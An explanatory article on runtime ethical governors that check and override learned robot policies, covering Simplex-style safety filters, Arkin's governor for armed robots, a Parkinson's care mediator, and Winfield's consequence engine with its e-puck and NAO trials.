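# Runtime ethical governors that override learned robot policies

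## What a governor is and why robots are given one

A runtime ethical governor is a layer of software between the program that chooses a robot's movements and the motors that carry them out. It checks each task or movement the program proposes and replaces any that fail. Control engineers have built safety layers of this kind for industrial plants and aircraft since the 1990s. The ethical version is more recent, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin published one for armed military robots in 2009. Such layers matter more now because many robots run on learned policies, which are controllers trained from data or by trial and error to turn observations into actions, and nobody can establish from the weights of a large neural network that it will never make a robot hit someone.

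### From instruction to motor

A robot arm that hands a person a cup of coffee might be controlled by a vision-language-action model (VLA), a learned policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. Given "pass me the coffee" and the latest image, the VLA outputs a short movement, perhaps three centimetres toward the person with the gripper closed. Without a governor, that movement goes straight to the motor controllers. With one, it first goes to a monitor, which measures or estimates a risk, for instance from the distance between the cup and the person's hand and how fast that distance is shrinking. A decision rule then compares the result with a threshold. If the result is on the safe side, the movement passes to the motors unchanged. Otherwise, the governor overrides it and the robot switches to its fallback behaviour, in which the arm slows, brakes or withdraws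 to a safe pose. The cycle repeats with the next camera image.

Every governor has three parts. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) call them the monitor, the decision logic and the backup controller in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial that grew out of aerospace control. Control engineers call the whole approach "run time assurance".

Overrides differ in how much they change. The bluntest is a block: the governor refuses the action. Blocking suits whole tasks better than single movements, because an arm in mid-swing has momentum, and refusing its next command leaves open what the arm does instead. A switch settles that question by handing control to the fallback. The gentlest override is the smallest correction. In each cycle the governor solves

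$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u \in U} \lVert u - u_{\text{des}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to the safety constraints,}$$

where $u_{\text{des}}$ is the command that the policy proposed and $U$ is the set of commands that the motors can execute. A governor that works this way is a safety filter. If the person leans toward the cup, a switch brings the arm to a halt, while a filter might only cut its approach speed and let the handover continue.

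Engineers disagree about whether switching or filtering behaves better near the threshold. Hobbs and colleagues warn that switching makes the commands jump back and forth, which wears out actuators, and they recommend filters as the smooth alternative. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, say filters have the same problem, since small fluctuations near the boundary turn the constraint on and off. Probably any override that toggles at a fixed line can chatter in this way. Jäger and colleagues also raise a problem specific to filters, which is that the optimisation may find no solution when constraints conflict, as they might for an arm with a person on either side of it.

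A governor also needs a rule for returning control to the learned policy. In the classic design, the fallback stayed in control permanently once activated, which would make a household arm useless after its first override. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) proposes two ways to restore the learned policy. The governor can simulate the policy for some steps ahead and restore it if no new override would follow, or it can wait until the robot is a set distance from the switching boundary.

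### Moving trust from the policy to the governor

The safety argument for governors comes from the Simplex architecture. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) wanted factories to be able to upgrade control software in a running plant without a bug in the new code shutting the plant down. They sorted the plant's states into operational ones, "mishap" states that involve damage or injury, and hazardous states in between. New code could then have any fault, as long as something simpler kept the plant out of the mishap states.

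Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explained the principle with a sorting program. In his example, engineers can prove a slow bubble sort correct but cannot prove a fast, complicated sort correct. They let the fast program rearrange the list, prevent it from adding or deleting items, and check at the end that the list is in order. If the check fails or a timer runs out, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and the proof of this doesn't depend on how that program works.

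A robot's command is harder to check than a sorted list, because often no test can tell whether the command was the right one. Sha proposed checking the state the command would lead to, and allowing the command if a simple backup controller could still cope with that state. He found the same arrangement in the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the region that the secondary one can handle.

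Phan and colleagues give the simplest worked case, a rover whose fallback is full braking. From speed $v$ with maximum deceleration $a$, it needs a distance of $v^2/(2a)$ to stop, so the governor has to switch to braking while that distance is still shorter than the gap to the nearest obstacle. In the coffee example, with invented numbers, an arm that moves at 0.5 metres per second and can brake at 2.5 metres per second squared travels another 5 centimetres before it stops. At 1 metre per second it travels 20 centimetres. A rule that waits for contact therefore acts too late at either speed, and one that starts braking at a fixed gap of 10 centimetres acts too late at the higher speed.

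Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid the crash. A governor therefore has to keep the robot in the safe set, meaning the states from which it can avoid the defined harm indefinitely. This set is smaller than the set of states in which no harm has happened so far.

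Current work applies this reasoning to VLAs and other large models. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe it as separating capability from authority. The learned controller proposes movements, but the robot executes only those that pass the governor's checks. The paper is a research agenda by fourteen specialists, so it records what the field recommends but doesn't test it. The practical advantage is that a company can retrain its policy every month without repeating the safety argument. Performance still depends on the policy, because if it keeps proposing dangerous movements, the governor will keep blocking them and the arm won't deliver the coffee. Hobbs and colleagues also advise against using a governor where a simple controller would do the job, because the extra layer adds components that can fail.

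### What the argument depends on

The monitor has to measure the facts on which the harm turns. Sha and colleagues simply assumed in 1995 that the states of the plant were observable, a fair assumption for much industrial machinery and a doubtful one for a kitchen. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a theoretical preprint still marked as a draft, put a price on the gap. Take two situations that call for different decisions about the same action. Let $\bar{\alpha}$ be the governor's risk of approving something unsafe in the dangerous situation, $\beta$ the chance that it withholds the action in the harmless one, and $\delta$ the degree to which its observations distinguish the two, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. Then

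$$\bar{\alpha} + \beta + \delta \ge 1.$$

Suppose the cup has a lid and the camera cannot distinguish scalding coffee from lukewarm, so that $\delta = 0$. Whatever its decision rule, a governor that permits a fast swing with 95% of lukewarm cups also permits it with at least 95% of scalding ones. The designer can add a temperature sensor, keep hot drinks away from the robot, or have the arm carry every cup as though it were scalding.

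The braking calculation also assumes that the governor finishes its check before the gap has shrunk. Jäger and colleagues put a Simplex governor on a wheeled robot whose learned policy imitated recorded driving. They measured the decision step at 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, which is under a tenth of the control period. The worst case, nearly 150 times the average, is the one that matters. Their governor checked only the robot's sideways error and heading error, and a governor for an arm beside a moving person would have more to check.

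The fallback must also be safe from every state that the governor permits. Braking is usually safe for a rover in an empty yard, but an arm holding a full cup may throw coffee over the person if it stops hard. If the person has already taken hold of the cup, a retreat to the safe pose pulls at their hand. Hobbs and colleagues describe an "interlock" monitor for situations where a robot is physically connected to something else and a rapid manoeuvre could cause damage. The monitor prevents the fallback from running, which protects the connection but leaves the original hazard in place. Some governors for arms, such as SARA shield, meet the condition by verifying a braking trajectory before each movement, though what counts as safe contact at the end of that trajectory must be justified separately.

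The last requirement is that no command reaches the motors by another route. Wan and colleagues require the robot to execute either an action from the approved set or the fallback. A direct wire from policy to actuator obviously breaks this rule. A shortcut that skips the check whenever the policy's confidence is high also breaks it, though less obviously, because an overconfident policy's mistakes would then go unchecked.

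### Checking the fallback while the robot runs

Proving in advance that a fallback works from every permitted state is difficult, especially for machines with nonlinear dynamics. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues replaced the advance proof with a check in every cycle in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021). The learned policy proposes one command. A second controller, which also needs no prior verification, extends that command into a sequence, such as continuing a reach briefly, then braking and standing still. The decision module simulates the sequence, or computes every state that disturbances could lead to. If all the states are admissible, and would remain so if the robot repeated the last command forever, the module stores the sequence and executes its first command. If the check fails or takes too long, the module discards the proposal and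 executes the next command from the sequence it stored earlier.

The proof is a short induction. The robot starts with a safe sequence, and the module only ever replaces one safe sequence with another, so one is always available. The proof assumes this initial sequence, a correct decision module and an accurate model of the machine. Mehmood and colleagues point out that safety alone is trivial, since a module that rejects everything is also safe. They therefore also prove that the governor never interferes if the policy's commands are always recoverable and both the second controller and the decision module are optimal.

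In one case study, neural networks steered fifteen F-16s across a circle. There was a collision when the networks flew the aircraft directly, but under the architecture all fifteen stayed at least 1,500 feet apart. For the coffee arm, the weak spot is the end of the sequence, because "stop and stay there" is permanently safe for a robot that touches nobody but not for an arm that has pinned someone's fingers against a table.

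### Proofs, bounds and test results

Claims about governors come in three strengths, which papers do not always distinguish. The Black-Box Simplex theorem, for example, is proved under assumptions. If the model gets a robot arm's braking power wrong, the theorem does not apply to that arm, even though the proof is still valid.

A statistical bound limits how often something goes wrong. Wan and colleagues cap the probability of any violation during a run at $\Gamma + \sum_t \varepsilon_t + \eta$. Here $\Gamma$ is the chance that the true state ever falls outside the estimated range, $\varepsilon_t$ is the chance that the approval step errs at time $t$, and $\eta$ is the risk left over in the design-time safety case, including the fallback. Such bounds are easy to misapply when a policy can retry, because an error rate for one movement doesn't hold for a series of attempts. For example, a monitor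 might wrongly approve a harmful movement 5% of the time. If the errors are independent and a policy keeps proposing harmful movements until one passes, the chance that one gets through is 40% after ten tries and 92% after fifty. Wan and colleagues address this by certifying the whole set of permitted actions at once.

Test results record what happened in particular trials. They can be persuasive, but they don't guarantee how a robot will behave in a new setting. *PIER* (2026) describes a gate that checks perceptual evidence before a manipulator acts. The system has no verified backup controller, and the paper warns against equating its finite checks with runtime-assurance guarantees. Zheng and colleagues similarly say that tuning thresholds on test data does not turn them into formal guarantees.

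### False alarms and misses

A governor raises a false alarm when it overrides an acceptable action, and it makes a miss when it lets a harmful action through. With a given monitor, moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other, and the right balance depends on how serious each error is.

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolls the aircraft level and pulls up when a crash is imminent. In May 2016 it rescued a student pilot who had passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues report that its designers nevertheless ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". One pilot had told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The designers based their threshold on a 1995 study in which pilots dived at the ground and pulled up at the limit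 of their comfort. An override is not considered a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Lift doors should put preventing collisions first, because a needless reopening takes only a few seconds, while a door that closes on a person injures them. Neither order of priorities suits the coffee arm well, because a needless hard stop can itself spill the coffee.

### Physical harm and ethical wrong

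Everything so far assumes that someone can define the harm precisely. This is often possible for physical harm. Hobbs and colleagues express safety as inequalities on the state, such as a distance of at least 30 metres between two aircraft. The designer of a robot arm can likewise set a minimum distance from a person's face or a maximum energy on contact. Control barrier functions, the mathematics behind many safety filters, turn such limits into constraints on each command.

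Ethical wrongs often can't be expressed that way. The arm can hand the same cup along the same path at the same speed to the adult who asked for it, to a toddler, or to a patient who must not drink before surgery. The distances and forces are identical, but the purpose, consent or context differs. Runtime filters rarely account for such differences. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that they focus on matters such as avoiding collisions and staying on drivable ground. Its own extension checks whether the car, after a command, can still reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within budget, all of which a program can compute from a map.

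Some ethical rules reduce to such a check, like a list of people who may not receive hot drinks. For the others, the inequality for the lidded cup applies again. If the camera cannot distinguish a patient who is allowed to drink from one who is not, a governor that relies on it will either refuse both or serve both. To tell them apart, the governor needs information from outside the scene, such as a medical record, and someone has to decide that the governor should consult that information.

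## Arkin's ethical governor

The idea of an ethical governor as a separate piece of robot software comes from Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, a technical report from the Georgia Institute of Technology. They named it after James Watt's governor for the steam engine, which kept the engine's speed within set limits. Their version would keep an armed robot within ethical limits drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that define when force is allowed on a particular mission.

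Arkin's team described the governor as a "bolt-on" component between the robot's control system and its actuators. That control system was not a learned policy. Arkin told Weng (2017), in the interview *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that his team had deliberately kept machine learning out of the military design because they feared a robot might start to generalise about targets in the field. But the governor takes only a proposed response from the controller, so it could also sit between a learned policy and the robot's motors.

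### From sensor data to a permitted response

For every lethal response $\rho$ that the controller proposes, the governor computes

$$G(\rho) = \begin{cases} \rho & \text{if } \rho \in P_{\text{ethical}} \\ \varnothing & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $P_{\text{ethical}}$ is the set of lethal responses that the rules allow and $\varnothing$ is the null response, meaning that the robot does not use force. In 2012 Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, also allowed the governor to substitute a different, acceptable response.

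Before the governor decides whether $\rho$ is in the permitted set, an evidence generator turns the sensor data, the proposed response, the mission boundaries and any outside intelligence into true-or-false assertions to which the governor can apply logic, such as "target is near a cultural landmark". It posts these on a blackboard, a shared store that the rest of the governor reads, and recomputes them each time the controller proposes a response.

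The rules are records in a database. Each is either a prohibition or an obligation, and each has a logical form. For the ban on attacking cultural property, the form is

`TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark`

where "discriminated" means that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. The record also holds the rule's legal origin and a description in plain language. These play no part in the decision, but they let the governor tell the operator which rule stopped an action. The laws of war sit in a long-term store that nobody can change without a special two-key permission, and the rules for a single mission sit in a short-term one. Every record has a flag that makes the rule active or inactive.

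A constraint interpreter then compares the rules with the blackboard. If $F_1, \dots, F_m$ are the active prohibitions and $O_1, \dots, O_n$ the active obligations, force can go ahead only if

$$\lambda \ge \tau \;\wedge\; \neg(F_1 \vee \dots \vee F_m) \;\wedge\; (O_1 \vee \dots \vee O_n).$$

The governor permits force only if the robot is certain enough of its target, no prohibition applies, and at least one obligation requires force. A single prohibition overrides any number of obligations. If no rule of either kind applies, the governor refuses by default. Many later governors permit actions by default and override only when a risk score crosses a threshold. Under Arkin's scheme, a household robot arm would need a positive reason for every movement, although a request from its owner might count as one.

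The term $\lambda$ is the perceptual system's certainty in its classification of a target, for instance as a combatant. The threshold $\tau$, set before the operation starts, is the certainty required for that class in the mission. If $\lambda$ falls short, the robot can try to raise it by gathering more information. Arkin and colleagues left open how to compute $\lambda$ and gave no procedure for choosing $\tau$. These gaps matter because a threshold of, say, 0.95 limits errors only if targets that score 0.95 are combatants about 95% of the time.

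The default of refusal also offers limited protection when the robot misses something, because a prohibition applies only when its assertions are true. If the robot identifies its target but doesn't notice the cemetery around it, the assertion about the landmark will be missing, so the governor will presumably treat the prohibition as not applying, and the attack can proceed. A rule against carrying hot drinks near children would fail in the same way if the camera missed the child. A designer could fix this by having each prohibition apply until the evidence rules it out, but that would cause more false alarms.

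An action that passes the logical test goes on to a collateral damage estimator, which searches through weapons and release positions for a combination that breaks no prohibition and does the least expected harm to bystanders and buildings. The estimator then looks up the tolerable level of harm in a table that ranks the target's importance from 1 to 5. If no combination passes, the governor blocks the attack. The governor can therefore correct an action as well as refuse it, but it looks for the least harmful way to reach the goal, whereas a safety filter looks for the smallest change to the proposed action.

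The last component, the permitter, controls access to the actuators. When the interpreter sends it a suppression message, it removes the lethal part of the response and the robot resumes its mission. The governor also reports the violated rule to the planning software and the operator so that they can find another course of action. This simple fallback works because an aircraft that holds its fire keeps flying, whereas a robot arm in mid-swing has no equivalent null response. Arkin's design therefore does not need the trusted backup controller of the Simplex architecture.

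### What the demonstrations tested

Arkin and colleagues tested the governor on a simulated unmanned aircraft. They set the controller to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to block. In one scenario, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside the zone where it was allowed to attack. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor suppressed the attack and reported the rule that prohibited it.

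In another scenario, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. A mission rule required the aircraft to attack convoys, and no prohibition ruled out the attack entirely. The estimator rejected release points that would have damaged either building and chose one that spared both but might kill the people in the taxi. The table allowed this for a target of that importance. The table's values and the weapon data were hypothetical.

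These runs show that the governor's logic produces the intended answer when its inputs are correct. The scenarios supplied the facts about each target, so the runs did not test how the governor handles a mistaken identification, or how often it would raise a false alarm or miss a violation. Arkin told Weng that the prototype was a proof of concept and that his team never intended it for use in the field.

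### A threshold on past mistakes

The governor's damage estimates can be wrong. Arkin's wider architecture handles this with a separate component, the ethical adaptor, which Arkin and colleagues describe in their 2012 overview. After each attack, the adaptor compares the damage with the earlier estimate, and if the damage exceeds the estimate by enough, the adaptor adds to a running total named "guilt". They stress that this is only a variable and that the robot feels nothing.

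In their example, the aircraft expects no civilian harm, but two civilians die and a building suffers heavy damage. The adaptor computes

$$0.75 \times (2 \times 1 + 1 \times 50 + 1 \times 25) = 57.75.$$

Each death adds 1 to the total. Exceeding the tolerated number of civilian casualties by one step adds 50, and doing the same with damage to buildings adds 25. As the total rises, the system disables the most destructive weapons first, and at 100 it disables all of them. The total cannot fall until people have reviewed the mission, though an operator who accepts responsibility may override the restriction on weapons. All these numbers are placeholders.

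This addresses a weakness of any governor that treats each decision as new, which is that it can repeat the same misjudgement indefinitely. For example, a kitchen arm that had twice gripped harder than predicted could lose its faster movements until a technician had inspected it. The multiplier of 0.75, which reflects the importance of the mission, is harder to defend. More important missions get a lower multiplier, so the same unforeseen harm restricts the robot less.

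### From the battlefield to the therapy session

Arkin's group later adapted the governor for health care. Parkinson's disease can stiffen a patient's face into a blank expression, which leads caregivers to misread the patient's feelings and sometimes to treat the patient with less respect. In *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Shim and Arkin (2015) designed a robot that would sit with the patient and caregiver and step in when either person's dignity was at risk.

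Shim and Arkin replaced the military governor's constraints with if-then rules, each linked to a set of phrases and gestures, because a mediator has to choose what to say rather than only approve or reject an action. They drew six rules from clinical manuals.

| Rule | Trigger | Example of the robot's response |
|---|---|---|
| No yelling | Patient's voice stays above their own average by a set margin for a set time | "Let's calm down now" |
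| No foul language | Number of offensive utterances passes a threshold | Same set as for yelling |
| No interrupting | Patient talks over the caregiver with more than an "uh-huh" | Same set as for yelling |
| No withdrawal | Patient stays silent longer than a set time | A question about how the patient feels, or a joke |
| Stay in the session | Seat sensor detects nobody for longer than a set time | A request to come back, while pointing to the seat |
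| Keep everyone safe | The situation matches a risk encoded in advance, for example from the patient's medical history | A warning and a request to stop |

If several rules fire at once, safety rules take priority, and the robot chooses at random between rules of equal priority. It speaks only one line at a time, but it can combine gestures that use different joints. It also keeps a short history so that it can drop an intervention that has already failed. Shim and Arkin planned to set the thresholds by experiment. The threshold for yelling is relative to the patient's average volume in the first few minutes. This allows for people who always talk loudly, but a patient who arrives shouting raises the threshold.

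This governor monitors a patient and a caregiver, and its output is the robot's own behaviour, so strictly speaking it does not override a robot's policy. Five of its six rules concern the patient's conduct, which is odd for a robot meant to protect patients from disrespect. A caregiver who shouts at a patient breaks none of the rules unless someone has encoded shouting as a safety risk. A specialist in occupational therapy who reviewed the rules raised a similar concern and asked for interventions that did not blame patients. Shim and Arkin revised the rules and actions after the review.

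The evidence that the interventions help is thin. *Intervening Ethical Governor*, a summary of the project, describes how Shim, Arkin and Pettinati put the rules on a humanoid robot in 2017, filmed simulated interventions, and interviewed people aged 60 or older about the videos. Viewers can judge whether a robot's remark seems appropriate, but trials with real patients and caregivers are needed to find out whether it would calm an angry patient or make a caregiver more respectful. In *A Robot to Provide Support in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Pettinati and Arkin (2018) corrected the one-sidedness with a model that also detects an inattentive or aggressive caregiver and has the robot encourage empathy in response. They were still setting up the study to validate the model.

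### The perception that the design assumes

The most obvious objection to the military governor is that it receives the hardest judgement, whether someone is a combatant or a civilian, as an input. Everything else depends on that judgement. The algorithm has a branch for enemies who have surrendered or are wounded, but this helps only if the robot can recognise surrender.

Arkin and colleagues called the robot's ability to make such discriminations a major assumption. By 2012 they conceded that it was beyond the state of the art in most situations, but they argued that machines could eventually discriminate better than people because robots can process data faster and carry a wider range of sensors, and networks can combine views from many positions. Arkin said in his interview with Weng that such systems belong only in very narrow situations, such as clearing a building, where their performance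 is more predictable.

That argument is reasonable for blurred images and slow processing, but weaker where the morally important fact leaves little physical trace, such as whether a person means to surrender. The inequality from Wan and colleagues applies here because extra sensors help only to the degree that their readings differ between the two cases. The therapy robot has the same difficulty in a milder form. Shim and Arkin chose signals that a machine could detect, such as volume and an empty seat, and left out subtler ones, such as a slight change of nuance in a sentence, although much disrespect is subtle. Arkin told Weng that recognising when a patient's dignity is under threat was the hard part.

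### Is ethics a list of constraints?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias rejected the whole concept. In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), he argued that the comparison with Watt's steam-engine governor is dangerously misleading, partly because it hides a conflict of interest. The owner of a steam engine wants its governor to work, whereas an army may lose an advantage each time its ethical governor works. In a German-language interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Andreas Matthias im Gespräch*, he added that the military writes the rules of engagement itself and that outsiders cannot inspect the code. He called for independent third parties to build such modules.

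Arkin's design partly addresses this problem because explicit rules are easier to audit than a neural network. He told Weng that he valued logic because its decisions can be explained to people. But an explanation helps outsiders only if the institution that owns the robot lets them see it. A company that sells robotic kitchen arms also has a conflict of interest, though a smaller one, because needless refusals annoy every customer while burns are rare.

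Matthias also objects to the view of morality that the metaphor implies. Watt's governor corrects deviations from a set speed, which suggests that ethics means correcting deviations from a known right action. In his view, this leaves out conscience and dissent, and it confuses laws and rules of engagement with moral rules. He is right about the mechanism of Arkin's governor, which can block an action that breaks a rule but cannot reject the rule itself. Once someone marks a prohibition as inactive, the governor stops enforcing it.

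His example of contradictory rules is less damaging. He told Reisener and Lehr that a civilian airliner could fall under two conflicting rules of engagement for Kosovo, which Arkin quotes in his book. One protects civilian objects, and the other makes enemy aircraft in enemy airspace legitimate targets. Arkin's algorithm resolves the conflict by always giving prohibitions priority, so the governor blocks the attack as long as the blackboard records that the aircraft is civilian.

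Arkin's broader reply is that he never tried to encode all of ethics. In the interview with Weng, he called it impossible to capture all human morality, or even all the laws of war, and said that the designer should ask which rules matter in the narrow situation the robot will face. Arkin and colleagues answered the complaint that a rule-following robot lacks compassion by arguing that the laws of war already require much of it, since they protect civilians and the wounded, so a robot that obeys them strictly acts with compassion. Following rules may be enough to prevent harm, whether it makes a machine a moral entity or merely a "rule-conformist", a question Slocombe and Dennis (2021) leave open.

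Arkin's approach works best where lawyers have already argued out the rules and where doing nothing is the safe choice. Care work often meets neither condition. Suppose a robot is prohibited from grabbing a person without consent but obliged to prevent falls, and the person it is helping starts to fall. Arkin's ordering puts the prohibition above the obligation, so the robot lets them fall. A designer can add an exception for falls, then another for people who have refused such help, but each exception requires a moral judgement that the logic does not supply. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) takes up a related problem, describing a three-year project on how a robot could reconcile the different answers that ethical frameworks give.

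## Winfield's consequence engine

Arkin's governor compares a proposed action with a list of rules. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, wanted a robot to predict the outcome of each possible action and choose between them on that basis. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) calls the predictor a consequence engine. It is a simulator that runs alongside the robot's controller and contains a model of the robot, its surroundings and anyone nearby. The engine can select an action that a simple prohibition would block, such as bumping into someone to keep them from falling into a hole.

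### The loop

In their example, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole. At the start of each cycle, the engine receives the position and heading of both. For each of the robot's possible next actions in turn, it simulates how both would move. An evaluator then rates the danger to each, where 0 means safe, 4 a low-speed collision and 10 a fall into the hole. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, a rule permits the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise, it selects the action that is least dangerous for the person.

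Suppose the robot has four options. If it stands still or turns left, it stays safe (0) but the person falls into the hole (10). If it goes straight ahead, both fall in. If it turns right, it collides with the person before she reaches the hole, which rates 4 for each of them. The person's ratings differ between options, so the rule selects turning right, where her rating is lowest. Whoever set the ratings made a moral judgement that a collision is less bad than a fall.

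In a post on Robohub, Winfield stressed that the engine only inhibits bad actions and doesn't control the robot. The distinction makes little difference in this example, because inhibiting three of the four actions amounts to commanding the fourth.

The simulator and evaluator are the governor's monitor, and its fallback is the alternative they rate best. One advantage for manipulation is that stopping is just another candidate, so an arm holding a full cup would stop only if the engine predicted that stopping was better than slowing down or moving aside. But unlike the backup controller in a Simplex architecture, the fallback hasn't been proven safe, and it is only as good as the prediction. The engine also needs alternatives to compare, so if a VLA proposes only one movement at a time, a designer would have to sample several from it or add a planner.

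### Two people in danger

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots. One e-puck had the engine, and others stood in for people. The stand-ins drove straight towards a virtual hole, 60 centimetres square, that they could not detect, and swerved if they came close to another robot. A tracking system supplied each robot's position. A laptop ran the simulator at about 600 times real speed, so every half second the engine could try about 30 destinations and look 10 seconds ahead for each. Instead of using the simple ratings, the team scored destinations by how close they were to the robot's goal, and gave more weight to closeness to any stand-in in danger.

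When the robot was alone, it avoided the hole in every run. When one stand-in headed for the hole, the robot drove across and made it swerve away, again in every run. The team then added a second stand-in, at the same distance from the hole as the first, and ran the experiment 33 times. Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, reports that the robot rescued both in 3 runs, one in 16 and neither in 14.

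In those 14 runs, the robot had enough time to save one of the stand-ins. The videos showed that it started towards one, turned towards the other almost immediately, and lost the time it needed to reach either. It did better in the other runs largely by luck. The stand-ins never started at exactly the same place and moment, so the engine sometimes detected one danger first, and the robot was already on its way when the engine detected the other.

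The robot wavered because the engine started afresh in every cycle and kept no record of which rescue the robot had begun. When two rescues score almost the same, a few millimetres of movement can reverse their ranking, and the robot turns round. Starting afresh was otherwise useful because it corrected the engine's prediction errors, for instance when a stand-in drifted off the straight line that the engine had assumed.

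Winfield and colleagues chose not to add a rule for choosing between the two because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. That is a good reason not to let engineers decide that children come before adults, but a weaker reason to leave out any rule at all. A robot that picked at random and stuck to its choice would not rank anyone, and it would probably have saved someone in most of the 14 runs.

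### Scores and the override threshold

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, replaced the ratings with continuous scores and added a margin for overrides. For each candidate action $i$, their "ethical layer" predicts how far from the danger the person will end up, $d_{h,i}$, and how far the robot will, $d_{e,i}$. It converts each distance into a safety level between 0 and 1:

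$$I_{h,i} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(d_{h,i}-t)}}, \qquad I_{e,i} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(d_{e,i}-t)}},$$

with $\beta = 10$ and $t = 0.25$ metres. The level is 0.08 at the danger itself, 0.5 at 25 centimetres and 0.92 at half a metre. Vanderelst and Winfield chose these parameters arbitrarily and report that other values give similar results. The desirability of the action is then

$$D_i = \begin{cases} I_{h,i} & \text{if } I_{h,i} \le 0.75 \\ I_{e,i} + \text{obedience term} & \text{if } I_{h,i} > 0.75. \end{cases}$$

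The obedience term is positive if the action carries out a person's order, negative if it disregards one, and zero if nobody has given an order. The robot considers orders and its own safety only when the person is not in danger. The formula is meant to reproduce the priorities in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put human safety before obedience and obedience before self-preservation. Vanderelst and Winfield used the laws as a convenient test case and did not claim that robots should follow them.

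The layer enforces the best action only if its $D$ is at least 0.2 higher than that of the next best. As an example with invented distances, suppose a person is walking towards a danger, nobody has given the robot an order, and the person will stop half a metre short of the robot if it blocks her way.

| Candidate action | Person's final distance | Robot's final distance | $I_h$ | $I_e$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
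| Carry on to its own goal | 0 m | 2 m | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Block the path close to the danger | 0.7 m | 0.2 m | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Block the path early | 1.1 m | 0.6 m | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Blocking early wins by 0.59, so the layer overrides the controller and the robot steps in. The formula is flawed, however, because its two branches use different scales. An action that left the person 35 centimetres from the danger would score 0.73, outscoring the second action in the table, which leaves her twice as far away.

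The margin is a form of hysteresis, which means the decision depends on what the system is already doing as well as on the current scores. For example, a thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 doesn't keep switching at around 20. Vanderelst and Winfield introduced the margin to stop the robot from switching between actions over differences too small to matter. It should also help with the two stand-ins, because once the robot is on its way to one, a second rescue with almost the same score doesn't divert it.

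But before the robot has started, the same margin can prevent a rescue. If the later blocking point in the table were half a metre from the danger, it would score 0.92 and the early one would lead by only 0.05. Read literally, the rule would enforce neither, and the robot would carry on to its own goal with a score of 0.08. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) describes a later version of the layer that compares the best score with the worst instead. The robot would then act, but nothing would stop it from switching back and forth between two good rescues, because the worst option stays bad throughout.

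Comparing each new option with the robot's current action avoids both problems. The layer would switch only if

$$D_{\text{new}} - D_{\text{current}} \ge 0.2.$$

From 0.08 the robot would start either rescue, and after that it would switch only to a much better one. The predictions could still start from scratch in every cycle, as long as the layer remembered which rescue it had chosen. Commitment matters at least as much for a robot arm, which has to brake before it can reverse. If the arm alternated between steadying a tipping pan and moving a knife out of a child's reach, it might do neither.

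### The humanoid trials

Vanderelst and Winfield tested the ethical layer on one of two NAO humanoids in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. The other robot stood in for a person. The arena held two small tables, one of which they designated as dangerous. About once a second, the robot with the ethical layer inferred which table the stand-in was heading for from the direction of its gaze. It then compared up to five destinations: the two tables and three points on the stand-in's predicted path, excluding any it could not reach before the stand-in.

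They ran four experiments with the same code and plotted five trials of each. When the robot's own goal was the dangerous table and nobody else was at risk, the layer sent it to the safe one. When the stand-in ordered the robot to the dangerous table, the robot went. When the stand-in walked towards the danger, the robot blocked its path, although this brought the robot closer to the danger. In the last experiment, the stand-in ordered the robot to the safe table and then walked towards the dangerous one. The robot blocked its path and then carried out the order.

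These trials confirm that the scores produce the intended priorities on a physical robot. They were an easy test of prediction, because the simulated person walked in a straight line and stopped half a metre from the robot, just as the experimenters had programmed the stand-in to do. It also walked at less than half the robot's top speed. A real person might walk around the robot. Vanderelst and Winfield expected that the model of the human could be the hardest part of the layer to build.

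### What model checking proved

A model checker is a program that explores every possible run of a system and tests whether a logical statement holds in all of them. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rewrote the consequence engine in a language for software agents so that a model checker could examine it. They put it in a simulated 5-by-5 grid with a hole in the middle, a robot and two people. At every step, each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

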